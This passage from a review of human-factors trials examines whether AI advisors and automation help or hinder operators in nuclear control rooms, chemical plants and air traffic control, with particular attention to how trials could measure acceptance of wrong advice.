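Wickens and colleagues object most to the experiment's choice of failure, because the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. For a proper test, they would have expected the system to become unavailable, suggest a wrong step or leave out something critical about the valves. A procedure system that keeps working might well help people manage faults, so a null result in this experiment would not contradict the lumberjack effect.

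The Halden researchers have since defended a broader definition of automation failure. Automation depends on sensors, valves and other equipment, so they argue that, from an operator's point of view, it has failed if any of these stops it from doing its job. In this case the procedure could not continue and the crew had to take over. Even a critic who agreed with most of the other objections accepted that many real automation failures take this form. How to classify them is a question to settle when choosing scenarios.

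The objection and the reply both have merit, but the objection matters more for an AI advisor. At Halden the automation stopped, which gave the crew a reason to look for the problem, whereas an advisor that names the wrong pipe gives no such warning. The experiment gave crews no wrong recommendations, so a developer can't use it to estimate b or to argue that licensed operators would catch an advisor's mistakes.

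Wickens and colleagues point out that the lumberjack effect is a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a fault, and that the experiment measured only the second. That is true, but the missing measure doesn't invalidate the other results. If performance after a fault really stays the same as automation increases, half of the prediction is wrong regardless of routine performance.

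### What the operators knew and what they felt

The dispute over situation awareness is about the questionnaire used to measure it. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight plant parameters had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues reply that an operator can know a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They also suspect that the questionnaire partly measures general knowledge of the plant. Other researchers have added that, by the end of a scenario, the crew may have worked out things it had missed when they mattered.

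The usual alternative is to stop the simulator, blank the screens and ask operators what the plant is doing. The Halden researchers consider this too disruptive for a crew in the middle of an event, and they say that no measure of situation awareness has been validated enough in process control. Their questionnaire was a cheaper successor to an eye-tracking measure, whose correlation with a pause-and-ask method was about 0.5 in absolute value in two earlier studies. This modestly supports the eye-tracking measure and only indirectly supports the questionnaire. In *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) also accuse their critics of a double standard, because the meta-analysis accepted indirect measures of situation awareness.

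Operators using more automation seem to have had a better idea of which parameters mattered. This does not establish that they knew the values of those parameters at the critical moment, and knowing the values is closer to what a crew needs when an advisor is wrong.

The operators rated the highly automated settings as harder to work with. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserve more weight, because the questions were directly about being out of the loop. The Halden team answers that unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation could explain the ratings, and that experiments would be unnecessary if researchers could trust opinions. The ratings can't replace a measure of performance, but experienced operators may notice that they are close to their limit before their performance gets worse. A trial that ignored their complaints would miss this early warning.

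### Whether eight crews were enough

A trial that finds no effect is informative only if it could have detected one. With eight crews, a simple paired comparison of two settings has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences across crews. A smaller drop in performance could still be dangerous in a reactor.

In *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning concede that statistical power may have been somewhat low for response time and task performance. Their best answer to the critique was to add equivalent data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which by their calculation raised the power to 0.94. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). But power depends on the assumed effect size, and a large p-value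 doesn't show that two conditions are equal. To show that, the researchers would have to report how large a loss of performance the data rule out and compare it with the loss a plant could tolerate.

Repetition is another possible explanation. All four variants involved a stuck relief valve, so crews might have learned to expect it after the first one. The researchers reply that they randomised the order and that many crews did not simply learn the answer. Some never discovered the block valve, and others used it in one variant but were slow to use it in the next. Randomising prevents practice from favouring any one setting on average, but with eight crews and four settings the balance can only be rough. Randomising also can't make later failures as surprising as the first, which people generally detect less well.

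Wickens and colleagues add that aviation accident reports often point to the same problems of automation and lost awareness. The reports show that these problems can affect highly trained people, but not how often, because they leave out flights on which the crew noticed the problem and took over.

It is still unclear whether a higher degree of automation makes licensed crews worse at handling the automation's own mistakes. No nuclear experiment on either side of the dispute has tested this directly. The Halden result is good evidence that more automation does not always harm a crew, and it is a reason to check results from students before applying them to control rooms. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning also caution designers about the lack of evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. But a lack of evidence for harm is a poor basis for approving an advisor. A regulator would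 need positive evidence that crews can recover from the advisor's errors.

### Other evidence from Halden

Jamieson and Skraaning compare this experiment with three others. One also tested automated procedures, on a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. The procedures made routine work more efficient (p < 0.014) but did not significantly change failure performance, situation awareness or workload. This supports the part of the lumberjack effect that concerns routine work, which the larger experiment didn't measure. But the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone, and didn't have to use the automated procedure. A later table in the same presentation lists them as licensed operators, which makes the evidence from professionals look stronger than it is.

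In 2009, a Halden experiment used far more automation, which took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power while operators stepped in when something failed. The operators had not worked with such automation before, so they seemed likely to lose track of the plant. Researchers searched for unusually poor awareness or performance, had a process expert press a button whenever the crew seemed out of the loop, and checked video recordings, simulator logs and interviews. They found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the operators seemed to be in the loop. After experts examined the 17, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The experiment was exploratory and also varied staffing, displays and scenario complexity, so it can't isolate the effect of automation.

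A 1998 experiment raises doubts about the concept of a degree of automation. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted its six scenarios into high and low automation. Years later, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting by counting how many controllers, protections and automatic programs were active in each scenario, how long they ran and how often operators had to replace them. They couldn't match the original classification, and by changing the calculation they could justify almost any other.

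Jamieson and Skraaning describe a similar experience at airlines, several of which gave up on fixed levels of automation because pilots combine autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in ways that can't be ranked on a single scale. If engineers can't agree on how automated a control room is, they can't predict a new advisor's effect on a crew from its place on such a scale, so they have to test the advisor in that control room.

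Halden has also studied automation transparency, which means showing operators what the automation is doing and why. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, conclude that it may be a powerful remedy when automation of individual components affects the plant in hidden ways. They warn against assuming the same for automation that acts as an agent. The Idaho crews asked for transparency too. A display can show that a controller is holding a valve open, but an AI advisor's explanation is another claim the crew has to judge, and it can be as wrong as the diagnosis.

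In 2024, Halden researchers were running simulator experiments on how operators respond when automation fails because of the systems around it, such as a faulty sensor giving it bad information. These experiments should come closer to the problem of wrong advice, since the automation may keep running as normal. The researchers want to establish whether such failures cause operators real difficulty before looking for remedies.

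### AI systems tested on graduate students

Newer AI research for control rooms has mostly not addressed these questions. In a typical study, a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing trained a neural network to recognise initial faults from simulator data, and it was 100% accurate across seven operating scenarios. No operators took part, so the study measured only offline accuracy, and its result is weak evidence of how the network would perform in a new scenario or with two faults at once.

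The same group built AutoGraph, which automates written procedures by turning them into clicks on a digital control-room interface. It uses a map of where each item sits on the screens and which menus lead to it. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a full-scope simulator of a Chinese high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. Six graduate students in nuclear science worked through five tasks with 29 steps in all. At each step, they had to find a reading and check it against a given value, for instance whether a pressure was 13.86 MPa. To create time pressure, the researchers promised a reward to whoever finished fastest.

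AutoGraph was faster than the students in every scenario (p < 0.001), but the software and the students each worked alone. Nobody used AutoGraph as an aid, so the experiment can't show whether it would make a person faster, or whether that person would notice if it opened the wrong screen. The tasks also leave out most of a crew's work. An operator who looks for a pressure reading during a leak has to decide what it means and tell the supervisor. Software that goes straight to the reading saves time, but it removes the operator's chance of noticing something more important along the way.

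NuHF-Claw (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, is much closer to an advisory agent. A neural network identifies the initial event from plant data, and AutoGraph finds the path through the relevant procedure. A simulated operator, based on a model of human memory, attention and movement, predicts how long the steps will take and where a person might get confused. A language model estimates the probability of human error from the circumstances. A final safety layer combines these estimates and sets how much the agent may do. The agent can help navigate the screens when risk is low, but when risk is high it may only make suggestions, which an operator has to approve.

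This arrangement keeps the formal decision with a person, but that person may be too overloaded to check the suggestion properly, since a prediction of operator overload is one of the conditions that triggers it. If overloaded operators approve nearly everything, b is close to 1 and the approval step gives almost no protection. The system may also be too slow. Its language-model component needs up to 150 seconds for a complex scenario, and by then a crew dealing with a fast leak may already have acted.

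The evaluation doesn't address either risk. The researchers report recruiting three graduate students, but the paper's discussion refers to six participants. Each participant spent 20 to 40 minutes on a reactor shutdown procedure. Three people would have produced at most two hours of data, while six could have produced the three hours reported. The researchers say the model's predicted times closely matched the students' recorded actions and that questionnaires supported its workload estimates. For one of the three operator roles, the model predicted a workload score of about 56 out of 100, compared with 33 and 37 for the others. An accurate forecast like this could help designers divide the work better. However, the study tested the model's predictions about people, and the researchers report no comparison of crews with and without the agent.

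Xiao and colleagues leave long simulator campaigns with active control-room crews to future work. They also say that the prototype models individual operators and doesn't yet cover coordination or communication failures between them. An agent could therefore predict each person's workload correctly and still fail to detect that the supervisor and the reactor operator are working from different diagnoses.

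## Process plants: performance, workload and awareness of the plant

In a refinery or chemical plant, an operator watches the process from a desk while automatic controllers make the routine adjustments. The hardest work comes when a fault spreads through connected equipment and each affected pump, tank and valve raises its own alarm. This can cause an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than one person can deal with them. *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (Chemical Processing, 2021) describes an ethylene plant that raises about 250 alarms when a refrigeration compressor trips. With an alarm system that adapts to the state of the plant, it raises about five.

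During an alarm flood, the operator has to pick out the alarm that matters, open the diagram for that part of the plant, work out the cause and find the right procedure. The operator then often has to switch a failed controller to manual, set the value and watch until the reading recovers. If nobody can repair the fault from the control room, a field operator goes out to it while the control-room operator keeps the plant safe. An AI advisor could help by flagging the fault early and recommending a response.

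### Four groups at a simulated formaldehyde plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe an experiment with such an advisor on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. They divided 92 volunteers into four groups of 23. The first group had a paper booklet of procedures and a list of alarms all in white. The second had the same booklet and alarms coloured by priority. The third had the coloured alarms and read the procedures on a screen. The fourth had the same setup as the third plus a box with the AI's suggestions, so comparing these two groups isolates the effect of the AI.

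Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the controller that feeds nitrogen into the methanol tank fails. The pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure falls, and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand before the plant shuts down or the tank implodes. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself fails. The operator has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime. In the third, a cooling control fails, alarms flood the screen, and the operator has to call the supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating until a field operator can make the repair. All participants did the scenarios in this order, so they faced the alarm flood when they were most practised and most tired.

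The main limitation is that the participants were not experienced operators. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, with some doctoral students and professors, and the mean age was 25. They had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures. They also worked alone, so the experiment provides no evidence about crews. Experienced operators would probably solve more of these faults unaided, so an advisor would help them less, and they might be better at noticing its mistakes.

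### How the recommender reaches a suggestion

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) explains that the advisor is built on a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables such as flow and pressure in which each link carries the probability of one value given another. The researchers took most of these probabilities from the physics of the plant. They then turned the network into an influence diagram by adding possible actions and the cost of each outcome, for example about $1 million for a tank explosion.

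The advisor finds faults by looking for readings that don't belong together. For a set of readings e₁ to eₙ, it calculates

conflict = log [P(e₁) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, …, eₙ)]

A positive value means that the combination is less likely than if the readings were unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nitrogen controller is in automatic 90% of the time and the flow is low 5% of the time, but both are true only 0.1% of the time. The ratio is 0.045/0.001, or 45, and its natural logarithm is about 3.8. The advisor then adds a possible fault to the list. If a valve fault has a probability of 0.1% and accounts for 90% of the cases with this combination, the conflict falls to about −3, and the advisor names the fault because it explains the readings.

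To choose an action, the advisor multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected utility of action a = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

where h is a possible state of the plant and U is the value of taking action a in that state. It repeats the forecast in ten one-minute steps, so it can warn of a dangerous pressure before the pressure gets there.

The diagram works with ranges of values, because exact values would make it too large to compute. In the first scenario, it recommends a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second component, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error on the process, with a reward for keeping readings close to their targets), narrows this to 5.6. If the second component's value falls outside the range, the advisor ignores it. This sensibly restricts the less transparent component, but it helps only if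 the range is right, and a wrong diagnosis could produce a wrong range.

The researchers built these models with the three scenarios in mind, and the model for the third covers only that scenario. The experiment therefore tested the advisor on faults it was designed to recognise. It still made a brief error when the nitrogen supply failed. It first diagnosed a fault in the control valve, then corrected this after a check ten seconds later. But no scenario included persistently wrong advice, so the experiment can't provide a value for b, the acceptance rate for wrong advice.

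### Faster reactions, except in the flood

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 21 participants from the group that had the AI with 21 from the group that had only on-screen procedures. They measured reaction time from the start of the fault until the participant switched the relevant control to manual.

| Scenario | Mean without AI | Mean with AI | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nitrogen controller fails | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 |
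| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 |
| Cooling control fails, with alarm flood | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |

The gains in the first two scenarios are large. Much of the advantage probably came from operators responding earlier, since the advisor could announce a fault before any alarm sounded. A more sensitive alarm might have produced some of the same gains without recommendations.

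Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analysed all four groups, with 87 of the 92 participants. They also found that the AI group reacted and recovered faster in the first two scenarios and set off fewer alarms. The AI group scored higher on "overall performance" in both scenarios too, but this rating is based on recovery time, so it is not a separate result. The consequences for the plant were significantly better with the AI only when the nitrogen supply failed (p = 0.004). The share of participants who failed did not differ significantly between the groups with and without the AI in any scenario.

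For the flood, the paper's two statistical models disagree about which support was best. These are modelled chances of success, not counts of people who succeeded:

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Coloured alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| The same, with AI | 31% | 45% |

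The regression's ranking deserves little weight. The model appears to code the groups as the numbers one to four with a single coefficient, which assumes that each added tool changes the odds in the same direction, so it could hardly have detected a pattern in which paper worked better than a screen. The Bayesian network can represent such a pattern, but with just over 20 people in each group, the gap between 52% and 31% could be chance.

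Direct comparisons are more useful. During the alarm flood, significantly fewer people failed with coloured alarms than with white ones (p = 0.034), but adding the AI made no significant difference (p = 0.18). The benefit of colour is also uncertain, because the researchers ran about 30 tests for each pair of groups, and one or two would be expected to come out significant by chance. Still, the evidence for colouring the alarms, a cheap change, is better than the evidence for adding the AI.

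One figure may count against the AI. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report a mean response time in the flood of 680 seconds with the AI and 788 without. Amazu and colleagues define this measure differently for the third scenario, as the time the participant kept the cooling under control, out of a possible 1,080 seconds. If the earlier paper used the same definition, the AI group lost control sooner, and a developer who saw only the label "response time" would mistake that for an improvement. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.08).

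### How participants used the advice

Many participants mostly ignored the AI. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that several did not notice its suggestion straight away and many preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had too little time to follow a full procedure. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. The advice was designed to be right for these faults, so ignoring it looks like under-reliance and may have reduced the measured benefit.

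Participants also had trouble following instructions from people. In the third scenario, the supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but the other alarms kept distracting them, and none of them concentrated on it exclusively. The same problem arises when an AI advisor adds another message during an alarm flood.

The lessons paper recommends hiding the AI's suggestions at first and letting operators ask for them if they can't solve the problem themselves. This might keep operators thinking about the plant, but it could also remove much of the speed advantage, which seems to depend on early warning. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using the advisor mainly when time is short, which seems reasonable, although the AI showed no clear benefit in the scenario with the most alarms.

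### Was the work lighter?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI reduced workload, but their data support this only weakly. Total scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. Only frustration, one of the questionnaire's six parts, differed significantly (p = 0.02 or 0.04, depending on the test), and one such result among six is not very surprising. Heart rate was somewhat lower with the AI, but the result was borderline, came from 31 people, and did not account for each person's normal heart rate.

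A later analysis, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), did adjust for such differences. Among its 41 participants, pupils were smaller in the AI group (p = 0.0029), which usually indicates less mental effort. Heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. The pupil result would remain significant after a correction for testing four measures. However, pupils also shrink in brighter light, and people with the AI spent more time looking at a different part of the screen. The AI may well have made the work a little easier, but there is little sign of this in the participants' own ratings.

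### Did people understand less about the plant?

The AI may have weakened operators' situation awareness, as the laboratory finding on degrees of automation would predict. The papers report two measures of awareness. Participants rated their own grasp of events in a questionnaire after each scenario, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Researchers also asked three questions during the scenarios, without stopping the simulator, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The AI group did significantly worse overall on these questions.

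*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) gives conflicting accounts of operators' awareness. The abstract reports that awareness increased, but the results describe it as lower with the AI. Averaged over the scenarios, consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups.

The lower scores may partly reflect how the researchers asked the questions. In the questions Amazu and colleagues list, the AI group had to say what the AI's suggestion was about, while other participants had to say which alarm to check first and why. The AI group also got its first question as early as the second minute, compared with about the sixth for many others, so its members had seen less of the event. Participants who couldn't describe a suggestion at that point may still have understood the plant quite well by the sixth minute.

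But these differences probably don't explain everything. The last question, asked after participants had acted, was what would now change in the system and why. Everyone got the same wording, and the AI group appears to have scored significantly lower on this question too, which is the most convincing evidence of a loss. People who had followed a short list of steps were apparently less able to explain what those steps would do, and an operator needs that knowledge to notice that a recommendation isn't working.

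Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest over-reliance as the cause. Abbas and colleagues report a correlation that seems to suggest the opposite: participants who followed the AI more closely had higher awareness scores. But two of the three questions this group answered were partly about the AI's suggestions, which gave an advantage to anyone who paid attention to them. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether relying on the AI weakened people's understanding of the plant. A new trial could answer this by asking both groups the same questions about the plant at the same point in each event.

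### Working operators at an ethylene plant

The ethylene study, which the Center for Operator Performance commissioned, had far fewer participants, but its eleven participants were operators at a Canadian plant who used a high-fidelity simulator of their own process. They had about seven years' experience on average and worked one at a time. The study tested alarm management and automated upset handling, not AI.

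The refrigeration compressor tripped, and the operator had to isolate the plant and discover that one valve had stayed open although the display showed it as closed. Each operator handled four versions in random order, each with a different faulty valve. The versions covered every combination of alarm load (about 250 alarms or about five) and control method (manual or an automated program called safe park). The program cut the operator's control actions from about 120 to eight.

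According to Chemical Processing, both tools significantly reduced operators' reported workload. Safe park also reduced the amount of gas the plant burned off before the operator found the faulty valve, while the better alarms made almost no difference. So operators can find their work much easier even when the plant performs no better, which a trial that measured only workload would have missed.

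Safe park may have reduced workload more clearly than the formaldehyde advisor because it did over 100 tasks for the operator, while the advisor only recommended actions. Familiarity probably helped too, since the plant had used safe park for about 20 years, whereas the students first used their advisor on the day of the trial. The ethylene operators knew beforehand that the compressor would trip and a valve would fail, so the study provides little evidence of how quickly they would have suspected a false reading during an ordinary shift.

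The study tested each operator under all four conditions, which made differences in skill between operators matter less and allowed it to find effects with only 11 people. The same design would suit a trial of an AI advisor. If the advisor also accepted the valve's false reading, that scenario could be used to test how operators respond to wrong advice.

Very few trials have tested an AI advisor with working operators in refining, chemicals or power grids. Even the earlier experiment that Abbas and colleagues describe in most detail, which tested software for choosing nuclear procedures, used 32 graduate students. AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, could provide better evidence if it tests its assistants with professional operators and measures effects on the network as well as the operators' opinions of the advice.

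## Aviation: controllers and pilots who accept or reject advice

Controllers who handle cruising traffic usually have to keep aircraft at the same level at least five nautical miles apart. Two aircraft on course to pass closer than that are in conflict. If their paths cross at a right angle, the controller could turn either aircraft behind the other, climb or descend one of them, or change the speed of one, and several of these manoeuvres would be safe. An AI advisor for this task recommends one manoeuvre.

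A conflict between aircraft has many good solutions, unlike a leak in a nuclear plant, which has only one true location. A controller can therefore reject correct advice and choose another solution that is just as good. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) finds that controllers mostly change headings in some studies but prefer to change altitudes in others. Controllers also consider the sector's constraints and whether they can give a flight a more direct route. Some like to keep aircraft much farther apart than the minimum separation. Advice may also arrive when the controller already has a plan, and checking the advice is then extra work.

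In the trials below, advice counts as right if it keeps the aircraft safely apart. Controllers may reject right advice because they prefer another safe manoeuvre, so a low acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that they distrusted the advisor or that anyone was in danger.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The European project MUFASA tested whether controllers would accept advice more readily if it matched their own way of solving conflicts. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the main experiment, which had 16 experienced controllers. They first solved conflicts by hand, meeting the same conflict four times without being told it was repeated. The researchers then presented the recorded solutions as automated advice, although no algorithm had produced them. Sometimes a controller received their own solution and sometimes a colleague's, which was different but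 also safe.

Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues' and responded to them faster. But they still rejected 61 of the 256 advisories based on their own work (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, so they accepted this kind of right advice about 76% of the time. All the advice was safe, so the experiment did not measure how often controllers accept wrong advice.

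Controllers may reject advice because they are inconsistent, because they distrust machines, or because the display doesn't show them why the advice makes sense. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested all three explanations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees.

To test for distrust of machines, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, which left almost no room for a difference between the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. Two respondents also reported accepting advice they disagreed with. The researchers had told everyone that the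 advice would always solve the conflict, so accepting all of it was a reasonable strategy. The 95% acceptance rate is therefore very weak evidence of how controllers would treat an advisor that can be wrong.

When the trainees tested the display, they accepted 14 of 18 advisories in their own style (77.8%) and 12 of 18 in a colleague's (66.7%), a difference of two advisories that could easily be due to chance. They said a richer display made the advice easier to understand, but it didn't change how many advisories they accepted.

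Inconsistency seems to be the best of the three explanations. Ten of the 14 controllers solved the repeated conflict the same way all four times by at least one of the researchers' definitions. But six always moved the same aircraft, seven always turned an aircraft to the right, and only three did both. In a later analysis, Westin found that controllers were consistent about broad choices, such as whether to send an aircraft in front of another or behind it, but not about the direction and size of the turn. A controller could therefore recognise the general idea of an old solution and still want to carry it out differently.

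Some of the rejected advice may also have differed from the controller's own solutions. Westin and colleagues mention that the original experiment mixed exact replays with averages of several attempts by the same controller, and an average of two sensible turns can be a turn the controller would never make. The simulator also allowed no altitude changes, which many controllers prefer.

The 24% rejection rate is still a useful benchmark. If controllers accept 76% of a new advisor's safe recommendations, its developer shouldn't conclude that they found the rest poor, because they might have rejected as many of their own solutions. A trial could measure this background disagreement in its own participants by including disguised replays of their solutions.

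### Personalised and transparent advice in MAHALO

MAHALO, a later European project, studied whether an AI advisor should imitate the controller or explain its advice. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report that 34 controllers took part and that they could analyse data from 32 (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden). Later accounts of the project give a total of 35 or 36. The controllers averaged about 20 years' experience.

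Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they worked through 18 short runs in which an automated agent did the routine work, detected one conflict and recommended a new heading. The advice followed the controller's own habits, followed the group's habits, or came from an optimised model designed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, regardless of preferences. The display showed the recommended heading alone, with a diagram of the headings and speeds that other traffic ruled out, or with both the diagram and a written explanation that included the planned distance between the aircraft.

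The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they derived the personalised advice from patterns they found in that controller's solutions, and it was not really a product of machine learning. The result is therefore evidence about whether controllers like personalised advice, but little evidence about whether a developer could produce it.

Controllers could accept the advice as given, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice and move the other aircraft. The researchers analysed these responses as ranks and reported no percentages, so readers cannot compare the acceptance rate with MUFASA's.

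| Site and scenario | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy, A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy, B | 7.7 nautical miles | No clear preference |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group |

Personal advice was among the favourites only in Sweden. Westin and colleagues think the planned separation explains much of this, since controllers responded better to optimised advice when it left about as much room between aircraft as they liked to leave themselves. They split the controllers at each site into two halves by how close their habits were to the optimised advice. If they compared the halves on every measure, display and scenario, they ran 84 tests, of which about four would be significant by chance. They report 11 significant results,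 ten of them in the expected direction. This supports the explanation, but the explanation can't be complete, because the Swedish controllers liked optimised advice in one scenario and disliked it in the other, although it aimed for almost the same distance in both.

The researchers expected controllers to respond better to more transparent advice, but they found no significant main effect of transparency, and the data trended slightly in the opposite direction. Their explanation is that a controller who sees the planned distance can compare it with the distance they would have chosen, and is more likely to change the advice if the two differ. In one Italian scenario, agreement with the personal and optimised advice fell as the display showed more information, while agreement with the group's advice rose.

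This isn't necessarily a failure of transparency, because a good explanation should make people less willing to follow advice that doesn't suit the situation. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) similarly reports that more transparency in a cockpit advisor didn't necessarily raise pilots' trust, but helped them judge whether their trust was appropriate.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, draw a stronger conclusion from MAHALO. They see the greatest benefit in highly personalised advice with little transparency, and say that controllers don't need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing. But a controller can't know in advance that the system is right, and an explanation is one of the few ways to check. MAHALO didn't test unsafe advice, so it couldn't show whether the diagram or the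 text would have helped controllers catch it.

The setting was also much easier than a real shift. The simulator ran on a laptop at twice real speed, with one conflict in each run and no radio calls. A controller with time to study a diagram may use it very differently from one talking to 15 aircraft.

ARTIMATION, a related European project, used an hour-long, low-fidelity simulation to compare three ways of presenting an AI's chosen solution: the solution alone, a heat map of possible solutions, or a visual story about why the AI had chosen it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 professional controllers and 10 students took part, and that the professionals were less optimistic about the displays improving performance. The controllers thought detailed explanations were more useful for planning than for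 urgent conflicts. The paper gives no acceptance rates and mentions no test of wrong advice.

Developers can also design advice that compromises between the controller's habits and the most efficient route. The 2025 survey describes an experiment in which controllers liked advice in their own style best, a compromise almost as much, and the fastest route least. It also describes a comparison of just two controllers. The more consistent one accepted a colleague's solution only when it looked identical to their own. The other, who had less radar experience, was willing to adopt one that seemed more efficient. If this holds more widely, a trial with new controllers would overestimate how much advice veterans will accept.

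### Busy sectors and a faulty altitude rule

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran a more realistic trial, though with a conventional algorithm instead of AI. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013) recruited 12 working controllers and simulated two high-altitude sectors near Kansas City. Each sector had a radar controller, who talks to the pilots, and an associate, who helps with planning and coordination. During each 50-minute run, traffic rose from about a third of the level that normally triggers an overload warning to 1.5 times that level.

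The advisor ranked possible changes of altitude, heading and speed. The researchers compared a baseline that had conflict detection but no advice with two versions of the advisor, one that showed advice only to the associate and one that showed it to both controllers.

The advice didn't significantly change workload or the time and distance aircraft flew. Controllers got fewer last-minute conflict alerts, which suggests that they solved problems earlier. They opened the menus containing the advice more often than the equivalent baseline menus, but Hah and colleagues did not analyse what controllers did with individual recommendations. More use of the menus could mean that controllers followed the advice or were looking for something better.

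The trial did include some unplanned wrong advice. Westbound and eastbound flights normally use different altitudes, but the advisor did not account for this convention and sometimes ranked an altitude meant for traffic in the opposite direction as the best solution. The controllers disregarded these suggestions and picked another altitude, which in one example lost about 20 seconds.

Controllers apply this convention all day, so they could see the error at a glance. A climb that looks normal but leads into the path of an aircraft the software has lost track of would be much harder to catch, so this result doesn't prove that experienced controllers catch bad advice. The report also doesn't include a count of how often the error occurred, so there is no acceptance rate even for this easy case.

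Controllers caused eight losses of separation, in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. Four happened in the baseline, three when only the associate had the advice, and one when the radar controller had it too. Although the simulation was fairly large and traffic was well above normal levels, there were too few losses to show whether advice made the sectors safer. If the three conditions had equal numbers of runs, the baseline would have at least four of the eight losses about a quarter of the time even if advice had no effect.

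Controllers rated the advisor as useful overall but complained that too many of its solutions were unacceptable, and some found it less helpful when they were very busy. The students at the simulated formaldehyde plant also got no clear benefit from their AI during the alarm flood. All the controllers said they needed more training, so a longer trial might have produced a better result.

### Eight controllers and an AI trained on controllers' decisions

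Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes a trial of a newer AI advisor by JARVIS, a European project. Eight controllers took part at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, each with a valid radar licence and more than ten years' experience. Over three days, they separated traffic with conflict detection alone, with detection plus advice from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions, and with detection plus advice from a method based on expert judgement.

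The third condition makes this design better than a comparison with and without AI. If controllers did equally well with both kinds of advice, the benefit would come from having a recommendation at all, and a simpler method that is easier to check might be the safer choice. The first real-time validation took place on 24–28 March, after a dry run earlier that month (ENAC, 2025).

SESAR, the European air traffic research partnership that supports JARVIS, said after the session that it was too early to report outcomes. The published descriptions contain no acceptance rates and no condition in which the advice was deliberately wrong. Eight controllers, like the eight crews at Halden, are too few to rule out a modest loss of safety.

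In March 2025, ENAC also hosted an experiment on controllers' trust in explainable AI in a simulated remote tower, where controllers watch an airport through cameras (ENAC, *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project*, 2025). Controllers can trust wrong advice as well as right advice, so a trial that measures trust also needs to include both.

### Wrong advice in older cockpit and dispatch studies

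Researchers varied whether the advice was correct in older studies of pilots and airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights. These studies used conventional software, but they remain some of the best evidence on how aviation professionals respond to wrong advice.

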